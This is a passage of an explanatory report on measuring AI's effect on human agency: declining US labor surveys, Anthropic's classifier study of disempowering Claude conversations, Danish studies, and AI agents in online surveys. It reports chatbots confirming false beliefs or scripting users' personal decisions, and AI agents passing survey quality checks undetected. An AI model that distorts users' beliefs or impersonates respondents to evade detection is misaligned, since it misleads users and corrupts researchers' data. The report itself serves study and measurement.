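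Averaging does not reduce bias, which arises when people who refuse to answer differ from those who respond. The evidence on this bias is fairly reassuring but old. Census Bureau staff found no significant bias in the unemployment rate from 2017 to 2019, but an overestimate of 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points when response collapsed in 2020. A BLS study estimated the 2020 error at no more than 0.1 point. Two other studies, which GAO considered weaker, found biases of 0.3 to 0.7 points even before the pandemic. None of the studies GAO reviewed covered the years after 2021. BLS analyzes bias in the employer survey every year but has not published the results, because it has trouble matching survey answers to the insurance records.

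Decker offers indirect evidence that the employer sample has become less accurate. He divided each large benchmark correction into error from the birth-death model and error from the survey, which arises when employers don't answer or their answers differ from their insurance records. The model caused 82% of the error on average in 2009, 2010 and 2012, but 34% in 2022, 2024 and 2025. In 2025 alone its share was only 14%, so most of that year's error came from the survey. The 2025 correction lowered the job count by about 0.5%, the most since 2009.

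The corrections are still small by the standards of economic statistics. Since 2004 they have averaged 0.3% of private employment, while revisions to gross domestic product have averaged 0.7%. BLS says it has not found that lower response rates led to larger revisions. GAO cites an analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that supports BLS by comparing 2022 to 2024 with the average for 1990 to 2019. Decker finds that the revisions BLS makes within the first three months have more than doubled, but he compares 2020 to 2025 with the five unusually calm years before the pandemic. His figure for the recent period is no higher than his figure for the 2007 to 2009 recession. The survey has probably become worse, but by less than the fall in response rates suggests.

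The loss of detail is clearer. BLS publishes employment for an industry only if enough employers in it respond. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2025, it cut its target from 25,450 monthly estimates to 22,900, then missed the lower target too. It no longer publishes a figure for breakfast cereal manufacturing, for example. If AI displaced workers in a narrow industry, that industry's statistics might disappear before anyone noticed the decline.

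### Staff cuts, a dismissal and a missing month

The surveys also depend on people whom the government can dismiss or stop paying. In February 2025 the Departments of Labor and Commerce abolished three advisory committees of outside economists and data users that reviewed BLS's methods. BLS told GAO that it lacked the resources to plan a replacement. A BLS statistician intended to present changes to the birth-death model at research conferences instead, but did not expect the audience to have the committees' expertise.

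Staff cuts have hit both BLS and the Census Bureau hard, and experts told Heckman (2026, *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin*) that the lost expertise will take time to replace. Even before these cuts, between fiscal years 2019 and 2023, the Census Bureau averaged 20% fewer interviewers for the household survey than it wanted, which officials blamed largely on tight budgets.

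On August 1, 2025, President Donald Trump dismissed the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after a report that showed weak hiring in July and lowered the job gains for May and June by 258,000. He said the figures were rigged but offered no evidence. The dismissal clearly resembled the removal of Graciela Bevacqua in Buenos Aires. BLS still published bad news afterward. That September it announced that its job count for March 2025 was probably 0.6% too high, which was close to the final correction the following February. But most of the hiring removed by the revision had taken place under the previous president, so publishing it did little to test the agency's independence.

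The insurance records offer better protection because they come from the states and BLS publishes them every quarter. Outside economists use them to predict the next benchmark correction months ahead, and Decker writes that these predictions have recently been accurate. A commissioner who inflated the monthly job figures would soon have to explain a growing gap between those figures and the records, or falsify the records too. The unemployment rate has no comparable protection. GAO did not examine whether either survey was safe from manipulation.

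The federal shutdown from October 1 to November 12, 2025 did more visible damage, because it left BLS and the Census Bureau with no money to operate. BLS did not publish the September report until November 20, and it released only partial data for October. Employers could look up their October payrolls afterwards, but nobody had interviewed households about the October survey week while they remembered it. The United States therefore has no unemployment rate for October 2025, the first gap in a monthly series that began in 1948.

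### What its users think of it

Even so, all 14 expert users GAO interviewed, including the Federal Reserve Board, Goldman Sachs and two former BLS commissioners, agreed that the jobs report met users' needs. Twelve found its accuracy acceptable, and the other two neither agreed nor disagreed. GAO asked again in January 2026, after the dismissal and the shutdown, and the nine who replied had not substantively changed their views.

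GAO did not choose these users as a representative sample, and it asked them about economic policy and business decisions, not long-term research. A central bank wants to know whether hiring slowed last month, but someone studying the gradual displacement of people needs categories that stay the same for decades and figures for small groups of workers. The household survey is fairly stable because BLS has changed its questions relatively little, but its figures for small groups are getting worse.

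Even a perfect jobs report would miss much of gradual disempowerment. A person who loses a salaried job and drives for an app a few hours a week still counts as employed if she reports the driving. People often leave out such work, and researchers disagree about how much of it the survey misses. A manager who keeps her job but only approves what software recommends looks the same in both surveys as one who makes her own decisions. Labor statistics can detect the loss of work, which is one way people lose influence, but they don't directly measure who makes decisions.

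### The price of an answer

In fiscal year 2025, BLS committed about $74.9 million to the household survey, not counting overheads such as rent. Adjusted for inflation, this was $1.9 million less than in 2020. Across 60,000 households, it comes to $104 per household each month, or about $150 for each household that answers. The full cost is higher because the Census Bureau also pays for part of the survey, from a line in its own budget shared with two other programs. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for the Census Bureau* puts the request for that whole line at $73 million for fiscal year 2026, a cut of $40 million.

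Surveying an additional employer costs much less than surveying an additional household. In 2015 BLS estimated that adding 85,000 employer accounts to its sample would cost $16 million a year, or about $16 per account each month. Payroll staff can fill in a web form, and the largest firms send a data file. The household survey sends interviewers to people's homes, which is the main reason it is both fast and expensive. BLS's share of the household survey's cost is about 22 cents per US resident a year. That is not a large sum for the only official monthly measure of who is out of work, but it has been hard to defend in the budget.

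Paying people to respond can recover some of the lost response. In a different survey, Census Bureau offers of $10 to $30 raised the response rate by 3 to 7 percentage points. Making the employer survey compulsory looks less promising. Five states and Puerto Rico already require employers to respond, but BLS officials see no noticeably higher response there, perhaps because nobody enforces the rule.

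### Running the old and new surveys side by side

BLS and the Census Bureau hope to save the household survey by letting people answer online. An interviewer would still visit in a household's first month, but later interviews could be online. This should lower costs and reach some people who refuse to talk to interviewers. However, when a household answers online, no interviewer would know that a person is answering, which matters more now that software can complete web surveys.

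The new method could change the reported unemployment rate without any change in the economy. An interviewer who asks whether someone looked for work last month can explain what counts as looking. A person reading the same question on a phone may have to decide alone whether browsing job advertisements counts. Suppose BLS switched to the web form in March and unemployment rose by 0.4 points. Nobody could tell how much of the rise came from layoffs and how much from the form. The same uncertainty would affect every later comparison with years before the switch, including the comparisons someone would use to detect a slow shift.

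The remedy is to run both versions for a time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) proposes a second survey of 45,000 households a month, which would cover the same week as the official survey but use the new method. Since both describe the same economy, a lasting gap between them must come from the method. BLS expects that two months of data would be enough to detect a gap of 0.25 points. The parallel run would last about 18 months and have its own interviewers, so it would not take staff from the official survey. BLS would eventually publish the second survey's estimates. This temporary redundancy shows how far the two methods differ, but other evidence is needed to decide which is more accurate.

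Before BLS redesigned the questionnaire and moved interviewers from paper to computers in 1994, it ran the new version for 18 months with 12,000 households. That helped it show that later changes in the figures came from the economy rather than the redesign. The same procedure would suit any office that wanted an AI system to ask questions or code the replies, since it requires no knowledge of how the system works.

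The whole plan would cost about $60 million a year. The parallel survey would cost less than $111 per sampled household each month, because that figure assumes it uses the plan's entire budget. Over 18 months, the plan would cost about $90 million, somewhat more than BLS spends on the official survey in a year.

So far the agencies have run only smaller tests. A 2025 field test covered 8,000 new households and 8,000 that had recently finished their time in the survey, too few to measure how the web form affects the results. The Census Project's *FRN for the Current Population Survey 2026 Field Test* (2026) gives 2027 and 2028 as the target years for phasing in changes. That schedule is hard to reconcile with a parallel run that has not yet started, since an eighteen-month run beginning in January 2027 would end in mid-2028. GAO also reports that a lack of money and staff may delay the online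 form.

In April 2026, the *LHHS Dear Colleague AI Data Collection Letter* (2026) from Senator Kelly's office requested $20 million to modernize the survey and $10 million to enlarge its sample. Even if Congress agreed, the $20 million would cover only a third of the plan's cost for one year. In August, the Senate passed a stopgap budget running to December 11 because most of the regular spending bills had not cleared both chambers, according to The Census Project's *August 2026 Census Project Update* (2026).

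The program for Brookings' *Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026), an event set for October 29, listed presentations by both agencies and a panel of experts who had moved other surveys online. Newsroom America's *Census Bureau to Host Webinar on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026) announced official updates for November 10. Neither announcement included a budget or a starting date for the parallel survey, so it remains a proposal that needs funding. Without it, the agencies will have to choose between keeping a method they consider unsustainable and changing it without the comparison needed to interpret the change.

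### Payroll records and online profiles

Several companies already publish monthly job figures without interviewing households. ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, bases its estimate on the records it generates in doing so, which cover about 26 million workers, roughly a fifth of private employment. Revelio Labs collects more than 100 million professional profiles from websites, along with job advertisements and layoff notices, and uses machine learning to standardize job titles and match people to employers. This makes Revelio's figure much closer than ADP's to an AI-produced account of the labor market.

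Neither company has a probability sample. ADP has data only on firms that buy its services, and Revelio only on people who maintain a profile. A larger sample does not solve this problem. Although Revelio's data cover about two-thirds of employed Americans and the household survey only about 0.03%, a warehouse worker without a profile cannot appear in Revelio's data.

The Richmond Fed's *Monthly Job Reports*, a brief from one of the US central bank's regional banks, compares both companies' data with the official employer survey from 2022 to 2025.

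| Compared with BLS's monthly change in private jobs | ADP | Revelio |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.798 | 0.691 |
| Same direction (gain or loss) | 89.6% of months | 89.6% of months |
| Within 50% of the official figure | 64.6% | 45.8% |
| Within 25% of the official figure | 45.8% | 22.9% |
| Within 10% of the official figure | 16.7% | 4.2% |

Agreement on direction means little here, because employment grew in most of these months and a company that always reported a gain would have matched BLS on direction in most of them. LinkUp, which compiles job advertisements from employers' websites, agreed with BLS on direction more often than ADP or Revelio did, but its correlation with the official series was only 0.530. The rows on closeness are more informative, with ADP coming within 25% of the official figure in 22 of the 48 months and Revelio in 11.

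These rows show how closely each source matches the official figure, which may itself be wrong, so they don't measure accuracy. GAO gives the margin of error for a month's job growth as about 130,000, at 90% confidence. If employers added 150,000 jobs, a company measured this perfectly, and survey errors followed the usual bell curve, the company's figure would fall within 25% of the official one only about 38% of the time. BLS's own first estimate for July 2023 was also off by more than 25%, at 26% above its later figure of 148,000. Differences of this size don't show which source is wrong.

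In April 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, BLS recorded a loss of 19.6 million jobs, while ADP estimated a loss of 6.1 million. The gap is about a hundred times the usual margin of error. One possible explanation is that BLS counts only people who received pay, while a worker sent home without wages may stay on a firm's payroll system. ADP's data missed about two-thirds of the largest fall in employment on record, when governments most needed to know its size. A shift of power through AI might happen more slowly, but it would also differ from the conditions in which these companies developed their methods.

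The 2025 shutdown further tested the private substitutes by removing the official figure. For September, ADP estimated from payrolls that employers had cut 32,000 jobs, while Revelio estimated from worker profiles that they had added 60,000. The Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data* (2026) uses the episode to show how hard private figures are to interpret without an authoritative one. Because the two sources can go wrong in very different ways, comparing them was useful for raising doubt, but it could not settle whether employment had risen or fallen.

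No private company offers a good substitute for the unemployment rate. Payroll firms record who got paid and job sites record who applied through them, but neither can easily tell whether a person who disappears from their data found work elsewhere, retired or gave up looking. People who have given up are central to any account of human labor losing its value. Finding them requires a survey that includes people who have no job and no application or profile on a job site.

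Private data are still useful alongside the official surveys. The Richmond Fed cites research that reduced the error in measuring current employment by combining ADP's records with BLS's. Decker and colleagues at the Federal Reserve built a job index from a payroll company's records, and such indexes have helped to predict benchmark corrections. In Argentina, Cavallo's supermarket prices similarly showed that the official inflation figure needed checking. Payroll data arrive quickly and in great detail, and payroll companies continue to collect them during government shutdowns.

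### If the insurance records stopped

The private figures are less independent of the government than they look. Once a year ADP adjusts its job count to the same unemployment-insurance records that BLS uses, which explains part of the agreement between the two. Revelio's basic data come from elsewhere, and the Richmond Fed does not describe a similar yearly correction for Revelio, though it notes that many private estimates use BLS data for benchmarking, weighting or validation. A company may also change its method or price without notice, or go out of business.

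Without the records, ADP could still report monthly changes, but nobody could correct the errors as they accumulated. The Richmond Fed illustrates such drift with data from Intuit, which sells accounting software to small firms. It started with the official number of small-business jobs in 2015 and added Intuit's monthly changes. The resulting estimate followed the official count closely until 2017. By 2023 it was off by about 680,000 jobs, or 4.8% of the total, though no single month showed an obvious break.

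The official employer survey would drift too. BLS's seven benchmark corrections from 2020 to 2026 sum to about −1.1% of all jobs, so without them the count would now be too high by roughly that much. BLS would also lose the list it samples employers from and the data it uses to fit the birth-death model. Decker argues that nobody outside the statistical agencies can reproduce the benchmark. Tax withholding records are the most plausible replacement, since nearly every employer deducts tax from wages. Australia's statistics office published weekly job figures from such data between 2020 and 2025. But these are also government records, and in the US the tax authority would have to share them with BLS promptly.

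An error in the records would be harder to notice than their disappearance, because BLS and ADP would both adjust their estimates to the wrong level and the estimates would appear to confirm each other. Such errors could come from payroll and tax companies, which filed the reports for about 40% of the employment in these records as of 2014. If a large payroll company's software misclassified workers, the mistake could enter the company's own published estimate, its clients' survey answers and the benchmark meant to correct both.

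The household survey would not inherit that error in the payroll records, because it samples homes and asks residents whether they worked last week. However, in 2024 it understated the US population by 2.9 million, mainly because the Census Bureau had underestimated immigration. It therefore counted too few people in work, though this hardly affected the unemployment rate. Its employment total is also too imprecise to reveal a small error in the payroll records. A large error would create a gap between the two surveys, as long as enough people still responded to the household survey.

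## AI companies' measurements of AI's effects, and what can check them

AI companies store what people ask their chatbots and what the chatbots answer, so their records show more than job statistics do about how much people let software decide for them. Because nobody could read millions of private conversations, the companies use their own models to classify them, then publish the totals. Researchers can check some of these figures against surveys, payrolls and tax records, but not the figures that bear most directly on disempowerment.

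### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published the most direct attempt at such a measurement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 1,499,397 conversations from Claude's consumer service, a random sample from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, work outside Anthropic and also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

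They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments are not really hers, or her actions go against her values. Transcripts seldom show a person's values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a man might ask Claude what to text his ex-wife, get the exact wording and reply "perfect". He has handed over a personal decision, whether or not the text says what he would have wanted to say.

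The study rated three kinds of distortion potential. Reality distortion potential arises when the AI confirms or supplies false beliefs. Value judgment distortion potential arises when a user leaves moral judgments to the AI, and action distortion potential arises when a user has it make personal decisions or put them into words. Four other scales covered conditions that might worsen these distortions, such as emotional attachment to the AI or a personal crisis. The ratings on each scale were none, mild, moderate and severe.

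A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, which left 110,233, or 7.35%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated these on all seven scales, following written instructions. Opus also summarized the conversations, software grouped the summaries, and Opus then coded descriptions of the groups to estimate how common each behavior was. People designed the scales, but to protect privacy nobody read the raw conversations in the sample.

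Opus found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Rates of severe potential for the other two kinds were lower, but still above one in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed a user in severe distress or crisis. Some moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of use.

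Opus also looked for signs that harm had followed. In 0.048% of conversations, a user had adopted a false belief and seemed to act on it. In 0.018%, a user had done something such as sending a message that Claude drafted, and then regretted it. Even rates this low can amount to many conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000.

### How far to trust the labels

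To test the labels, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus chose the same level for 74% of the 350 ratings and came within one level for 96%. The 96% figure is weaker than it sounds because, on a four-level scale, a classifier that always answered "mild" would also come within one level unless the person had chosen "severe".

The test is least informative about rare events, which are the ones that matter here. A rate of 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that Opus rated. If Opus wrongly labeled 1 in 100 of the conversations it rated as severe, those errors alone could account for nearly the whole figure. Even if it made no such error in the 50 test conversations, a true error rate of several percent would remain plausible. The test conversations were also unlike the rest. All were in English and came from users who had chosen to rate Claude's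 answers, and the researchers had deliberately included many that looked severe.

Mistakes in the other direction are also likely. In a trial on 5,000 conversations, Haiku's screening removed 12% of the conversations that the full ratings would have marked moderate or severe on at least one scale. The trial compared two Claude models, so it could not reveal conversations that both misclassify. The published margins of error do not cover these errors. Sharma and colleagues give a range of 0.045% to 0.052% for users acting on false beliefs. The range is narrow because the sample is huge, and it would be just as narrow if Opus had consistently misapplied the rating scale.

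Opus also had to identify which beliefs were false, using its own estimate of expert consensus. Claude models had produced the answers it was evaluating, so if they and Opus had learned the same falsehood in training, Claude would repeat it to the user and Opus would not flag it.

Sharma and colleagues report one mistake that Opus made. It was supposed to flag users who treated the AI as an authority over them, but in the second most common group it flagged, users made Claude address them as "Master" or act as their servant. The summaries made this reversal obvious. A mistake that did not form such a recognizable group could easily have gone unnoticed.

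They warn against treating their rates as precise. The comparison between topics is more reliable than the rates, because the same false-alarm rate across topics could not produce 8% for relationships and under 1% for software. But Opus may well make more errors on relationships than on software, and those errors could explain part of the gap.

### What a conversation log leaves out

Sharma and colleagues analyzed each conversation separately. A woman who follows Claude's advice to leave her husband and regrets it a month later has little reason to go back and tell Claude. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their measured rates of actual harm are probably too low, but this is right only if there were few false alarms.

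The logs are also poor at showing gradual change. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers had to study the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Changes in topic do not explain the rise, but it might come from a change in who gives ratings. As Claude makes fewer simple mistakes, fewer people may complain about them, which would make conversations about personal crises a larger share of the rated ones.

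Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation. A satisfaction survey would therefore probably miss the problem, or even count it as a success. This is the best argument for not relying only on users' own opinions, since the classifier provides evidence here that asking them would not.

But most of what Kulveit and colleagues worry about happens outside these conversations. An applicant rejected by a bank's software doesn't appear in chat logs, and neither does a clerk whose employer stopped hiring. Sharma and colleagues say they measure something narrower, and suggest it could contribute to the broader problem if teams of people and AI systems outcompete people who work without AI.

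### The companies' economic reports

Anthropic also publishes an Economic Index, which describes what people use Claude for. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) says it produces the measures by asking Claude questions about anonymized transcripts, such as how much autonomy the user gave Claude. In mid-November, the newest edition on Anthropic's dashboard was from June. For that edition, Anthropic (2026) replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling and added a classifier for what each conversation produced. About 35% of conversations were personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends.

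The June edition also linked about 9,700 survey answers to the same people's usage. The respondents were far from typical workers, as about 30% had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, and reported learning as much as everyone else. Anthropic points out that people can lose skills while feeling that they are learning, so these answers do not show whether delegation makes people more dependent.

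Linking the two sources showed that the logs understate how far AI has entered management. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. The index assigns each task to the occupation that usually does it, so when a manager has Claude write a program, the session counts toward programming. Anthropic could discover this undercount only by asking people.

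OpenAI's equivalent is called Signals. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) covers free and paid individual plans, but not the accounts that employers buy. Its data run to June 2026 and include age trends for 111 countries, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*. *What ChatGPT Users Want* describes an earlier study by OpenAI and a Harvard economist, which drew 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations. That study found that more than 70% of use was unrelated to work, DESIblitz reported. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026) reports that the balance between work and other use that quarter continued in line with past trends.

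### Danish tax records

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed workers instead of studying conversations. With Statistics Denmark, they invited 115,000 people in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could plausibly affect, including accountants, journalists, teachers and software developers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024, and the researchers linked each answer to the tax authorities' monthly records of earnings and hours. The response rate was only 22%, but the researchers randomly varied the incentives to take part, which let them check whether reluctant people would have changed the results. They found no sign of it.

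They estimated the effect of chatbots by comparing two changes:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before).

If pay rose by 6% both among people who used chatbots and among similar people who did not, the estimated effect is zero. The estimated effects on earnings, hours and wages were close to zero, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. This held even for people who used chatbots every day or said they saved a lot of time.

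The formula cannot detect effects that fall equally on people who use AI and people who don't, which matters for gradual disempowerment. If AI lowered the pay of every accountant in Denmark equally, including those who never used it, the two changes would cancel out. The records also stop in December 2024, before AI agents became common at work, so the result is weak evidence about 2026.

The survey did find large changes in what people do at work. Many users had taken on new tasks, and 35% of the new AI-related work was checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring their students' use of it. No AI company's logs could show this, because these teachers have no conversations to classify.

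A second Danish study, *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, September 2026), is less comforting. This working paper from Denmark's central bank used an official survey of firms' technology to identify those that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025, these firms had fallen 11% further behind their own earlier employment trend than other firms had. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people but did not lay off more.

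The two studies may both be right. Bonin and colleagues had nearly another year of records and looked at firms in general, while Humlum and Vestergaard studied workplaces in 11 occupations and compared those that encouraged chatbots with those that did not. But Bonin and colleagues found a gap of 6% after two years, so the extra months may not explain all of the difference. Other researchers could investigate it by applying one study's method to the other's firms if they had access to the national records of individual jobs that both teams used.

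### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known US evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company that also publishes monthly job figures. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analyzed ADP's records for millions of workers through June 2026. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed jobs. The gap was 16% in the paper's November 2025 version. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job loss.

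Payroll records do not show whether an employer uses AI. The study therefore relies on estimates of which occupations AI could affect, and anything else that hurt those occupations after 2022 might look like an effect of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danish workers, but it was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. The 2025 version of the payroll study also used Anthropic's classification of Claude conversations to separate jobs that AI automates from jobs where it assists, so to that extent it is not an independent check on Anthropic.

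*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the official household survey and found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking. This is consistent with the payroll figures, because a graduate who would once have become a programmer and now waits tables lowers the number of young programmers in ADP's data but counts as employed in the household survey.

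Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. The sample is far from neutral because these companies are Anthropic's customers, but the finding agrees with the central bank's records and was not obviously convenient for Anthropic to publish.

### How much work do people do with AI?

The Census Bureau and Gallup ask firms and workers directly about AI use. The bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks a large sample of firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In late 2025 the bureau widened the question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function, which raised the share of firms reporting AI use. About a quarter of US businesses now use AI, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup surveys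 employees every quarter from a panel it recruits by random sampling. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% said they used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% said they used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026).

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, late 2026 | US businesses that use AI | About 25% |
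| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | US employees who use it daily | 16% |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, late 2024 | Workers in 11 Danish occupations who had ever used a chatbot at work | 41% without employer support, 93% with full support |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | Claude conversations that are not personal | About 65% on weekdays |
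| OpenAI, 2025 | ChatGPT use that is for work | Under 30% |

Most of the differences arise because the Census Bureau counts firms and Gallup counts people. For example, if there are nine firms with five employees each and one with 955, and only the large firm uses AI, then 10% of firms use it but over 95% of workers have an employer that does. Gallup's two figures come from the same people in the same survey, but they differ by a factor of three because one measures daily use and the other measures use a few times a year.

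None of the figures measures the share of work done with AI. If the 16% who use AI daily spent one hour in eight on it, and everyone else's use were negligible, people would be using AI for 2% of all working hours, which would be consistent with every other figure in the table. At the other extreme, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents at the company were working six times as many hours as employees. By that measure AI did 86% of the work, although several agents can run at once and nobody knows how many agent hours equal one hour of a person's work.

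The two companies' figures differ mainly because their customers and definitions differ. Claude is popular with programmers, while OpenAI's figure leaves out accounts that employers pay for. Anthropic also has a separate category for coursework, so the 65% includes students' essays. With only two categories, those essays would have to go in one or the other, which could shift the total by several points without any classification errors.

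Some of the disagreement probably comes from respondents' mistakes. Among workers in Denmark whose employers did not encourage chatbot use, supply a chatbot or offer training, 41% had still used one for work. A business owner who answers the Census Bureau may not know about such use, and an employee may not know that the software she uses contains AI. Measuring these mistakes would require asking both the owner and the staff of the same firm. Humlum and Vestergaard did something close to this when they compared coworkers' answers about their employer's policy and found that the answers largely agreed.

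### The case for the companies' figures

The companies' data is far more detailed than any survey's. Anthropic can see that requests for recipes peak at 6 p.m., at 2.3 times their average rate, and that people ask for advice about sleep around 5 a.m. People could not report their own habits so exactly. The companies also publish sooner. The June edition described that spring's conversations, while the current version of the Danish survey of late 2024 came out in March 2026.

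Such patterns are also a modest test of the labels. On April 14, the day before US tax returns were due, questions about taxes were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A classifier that assigned topics badly would not have produced that jump. However, taxes are an easy topic to recognize, and researchers can't use a public calendar to predict when people will give up their moral judgment, so they can't check labels for that behavior in the same way.

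The companies also publish bad news. Anthropic has reported that users like conversations that may disempower them, and that its own technical hiring includes a smaller share of junior staff. It published both findings voluntarily, and a rule that made every such result a liability might lead companies to stop looking. But voluntary publication also lets a company drop a series that becomes embarrassing, or change its method so that new results can't be compared with those from earlier years. To keep results comparable, a company that replaces its classifier could run the old and new versions on the same conversations and publish both results. US statisticians plan the same remedy for their household survey, where it would cost much more.

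### What an outsider can reproduce

To replicate the 0.076% figure, an outsider would need the December conversations or a random sample of them, the instructions given to Opus, access to the same version of Opus, and enough human ratings to estimate its mistakes. Sharma and colleagues have published the instructions and the scales, so anyone can apply them to conversations from other chatbots to see how the method works there. The December conversations are private, and because Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after a time, even Anthropic may no longer be able to repeat the measurement.

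Outsiders can get more of the economic data, but only as totals. Anthropic releases monthly figures broken down by product. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) provides downloadable tables and describes the method. Researchers can use these to redraw the companies' charts or compare countries, but they cannot read the underlying messages to check, for example, whether the classifier treats job applications as personal use.

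Outside researchers can be given access to private records, as they are in Denmark. Humlum works at the University of Chicago, but he could link people's survey answers to their tax records because Statistics Denmark replaces their identity numbers with codes. An AI company could let outside researchers rate a random sample of conversations on the company's computers, with the users' consent. The labor would be affordable, since one person spending ten minutes on each conversation could reread all 1,140 that Opus rated severe for reality distortion in about five working weeks. Finding the cases that Opus missed would take a larger sample.

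Researchers could also collect data without the companies by recruiting a random sample of the public and asking for their chat histories from every service they use. The sample would include people who never use AI, and later interviews could establish who acted on a chatbot's advice and who regretted it. But many people would refuse to share conversations about their marriage or health, which are the topics with the highest rates in Opus's results.

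## Online opinion surveys and machine respondents

AI companies' records cover only people who use their products, and they show what those people ask for, not whether they still feel in charge of their lives. To find that out, researchers have to survey a sample of the public. They often do this online, where answers are cheap and arrive quickly, but AI has made it harder to know who is answering.

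AI can enter an opinion survey in three ways. An AI agent can pose as a respondent without the researcher noticing, a real respondent can ask a chatbot for help, or the researcher can use a model to simulate respondents instead of surveying people. Reports about fake respondents often group these together, although they differ in how common they are and what anyone can do about them.

### Who gets to answer

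Many cheap online surveys use opt-in panels, which anyone can join and whose members are usually paid a small amount per survey. For a probability sample, like the one used to estimate the US unemployment rate, researchers pick people at random and contact them by post, by telephone or in person. People may still answer on a website, but they can't sign themselves up.

Fraud is much less profitable when a survey panel recruits by letter from randomly chosen home addresses and allows each person one account, as Pew Research Center's does. In Pew's *Q&A* (2026), Courtney Kennedy, who oversees survey methods at the US polling organization, imagines a fraudster whose five AI accounts each complete 200 surveys a day at $1 a survey, which would earn $30,000 a month. Pew's panel members take fewer than two surveys a month on average, for about $11 each, so one who had AI answer them all would earn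 about $22 a month. Kennedy is defending her employer's method with invented figures, but she is right that large-scale fraud needs many accounts.

Kennedy accepts that opt-in surveys can match probability samples on a question such as presidential approval. They do badly with young adults and rare behavior, partly because people who rush through surveys for money tend to answer yes. If 5% of respondents said yes to everything, a president with 45% approval would appear to have just under 48%, but an experience that 1% of people have had would look about six times as common as it is.

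The 5% figure is realistic. Justin Sulik, a psychologist quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, estimates that 5% to 10% of online data is junk, depending on the platform. Serious harm from relying on AI is probably rare. Anthropic's classifier flagged signs of it in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, and a survey with that much junk could not measure anything that rare.

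### Are machines answering unnoticed?

In November 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood showed in the journal PNAS that an AI agent could pass the standard quality checks of online surveys, according to the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). Researchers have since argued about whether such agents are common in practice.

A study funded by Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, suggests that machine respondents are rare at most of the sources it tested. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a person had probably not written. The exception was Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where the figure was about 16% of 400 responses. The abstract of the study, *AI Agent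 Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, instead reports 13 samples from 10 platforms and gives 11% to 16% for Mechanical Turk.

Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate, objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the outcome and has not let outside researchers use its detector. In a trial, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and none of the 124 completed by people. But the trial used only five agents, 25 times each, so it is weak evidence about agents built to evade detection.

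The flagged responses were of poor quality, while the AI agents that the researchers ran through the survey outperformed people on nearly all measures. Andrew Gordon, the lead author and a Prolific employee, concludes that the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots. That is plausible, but ordinary quality checks would not reveal a modern agent that performs this well, so the low count depends on the closed detector.

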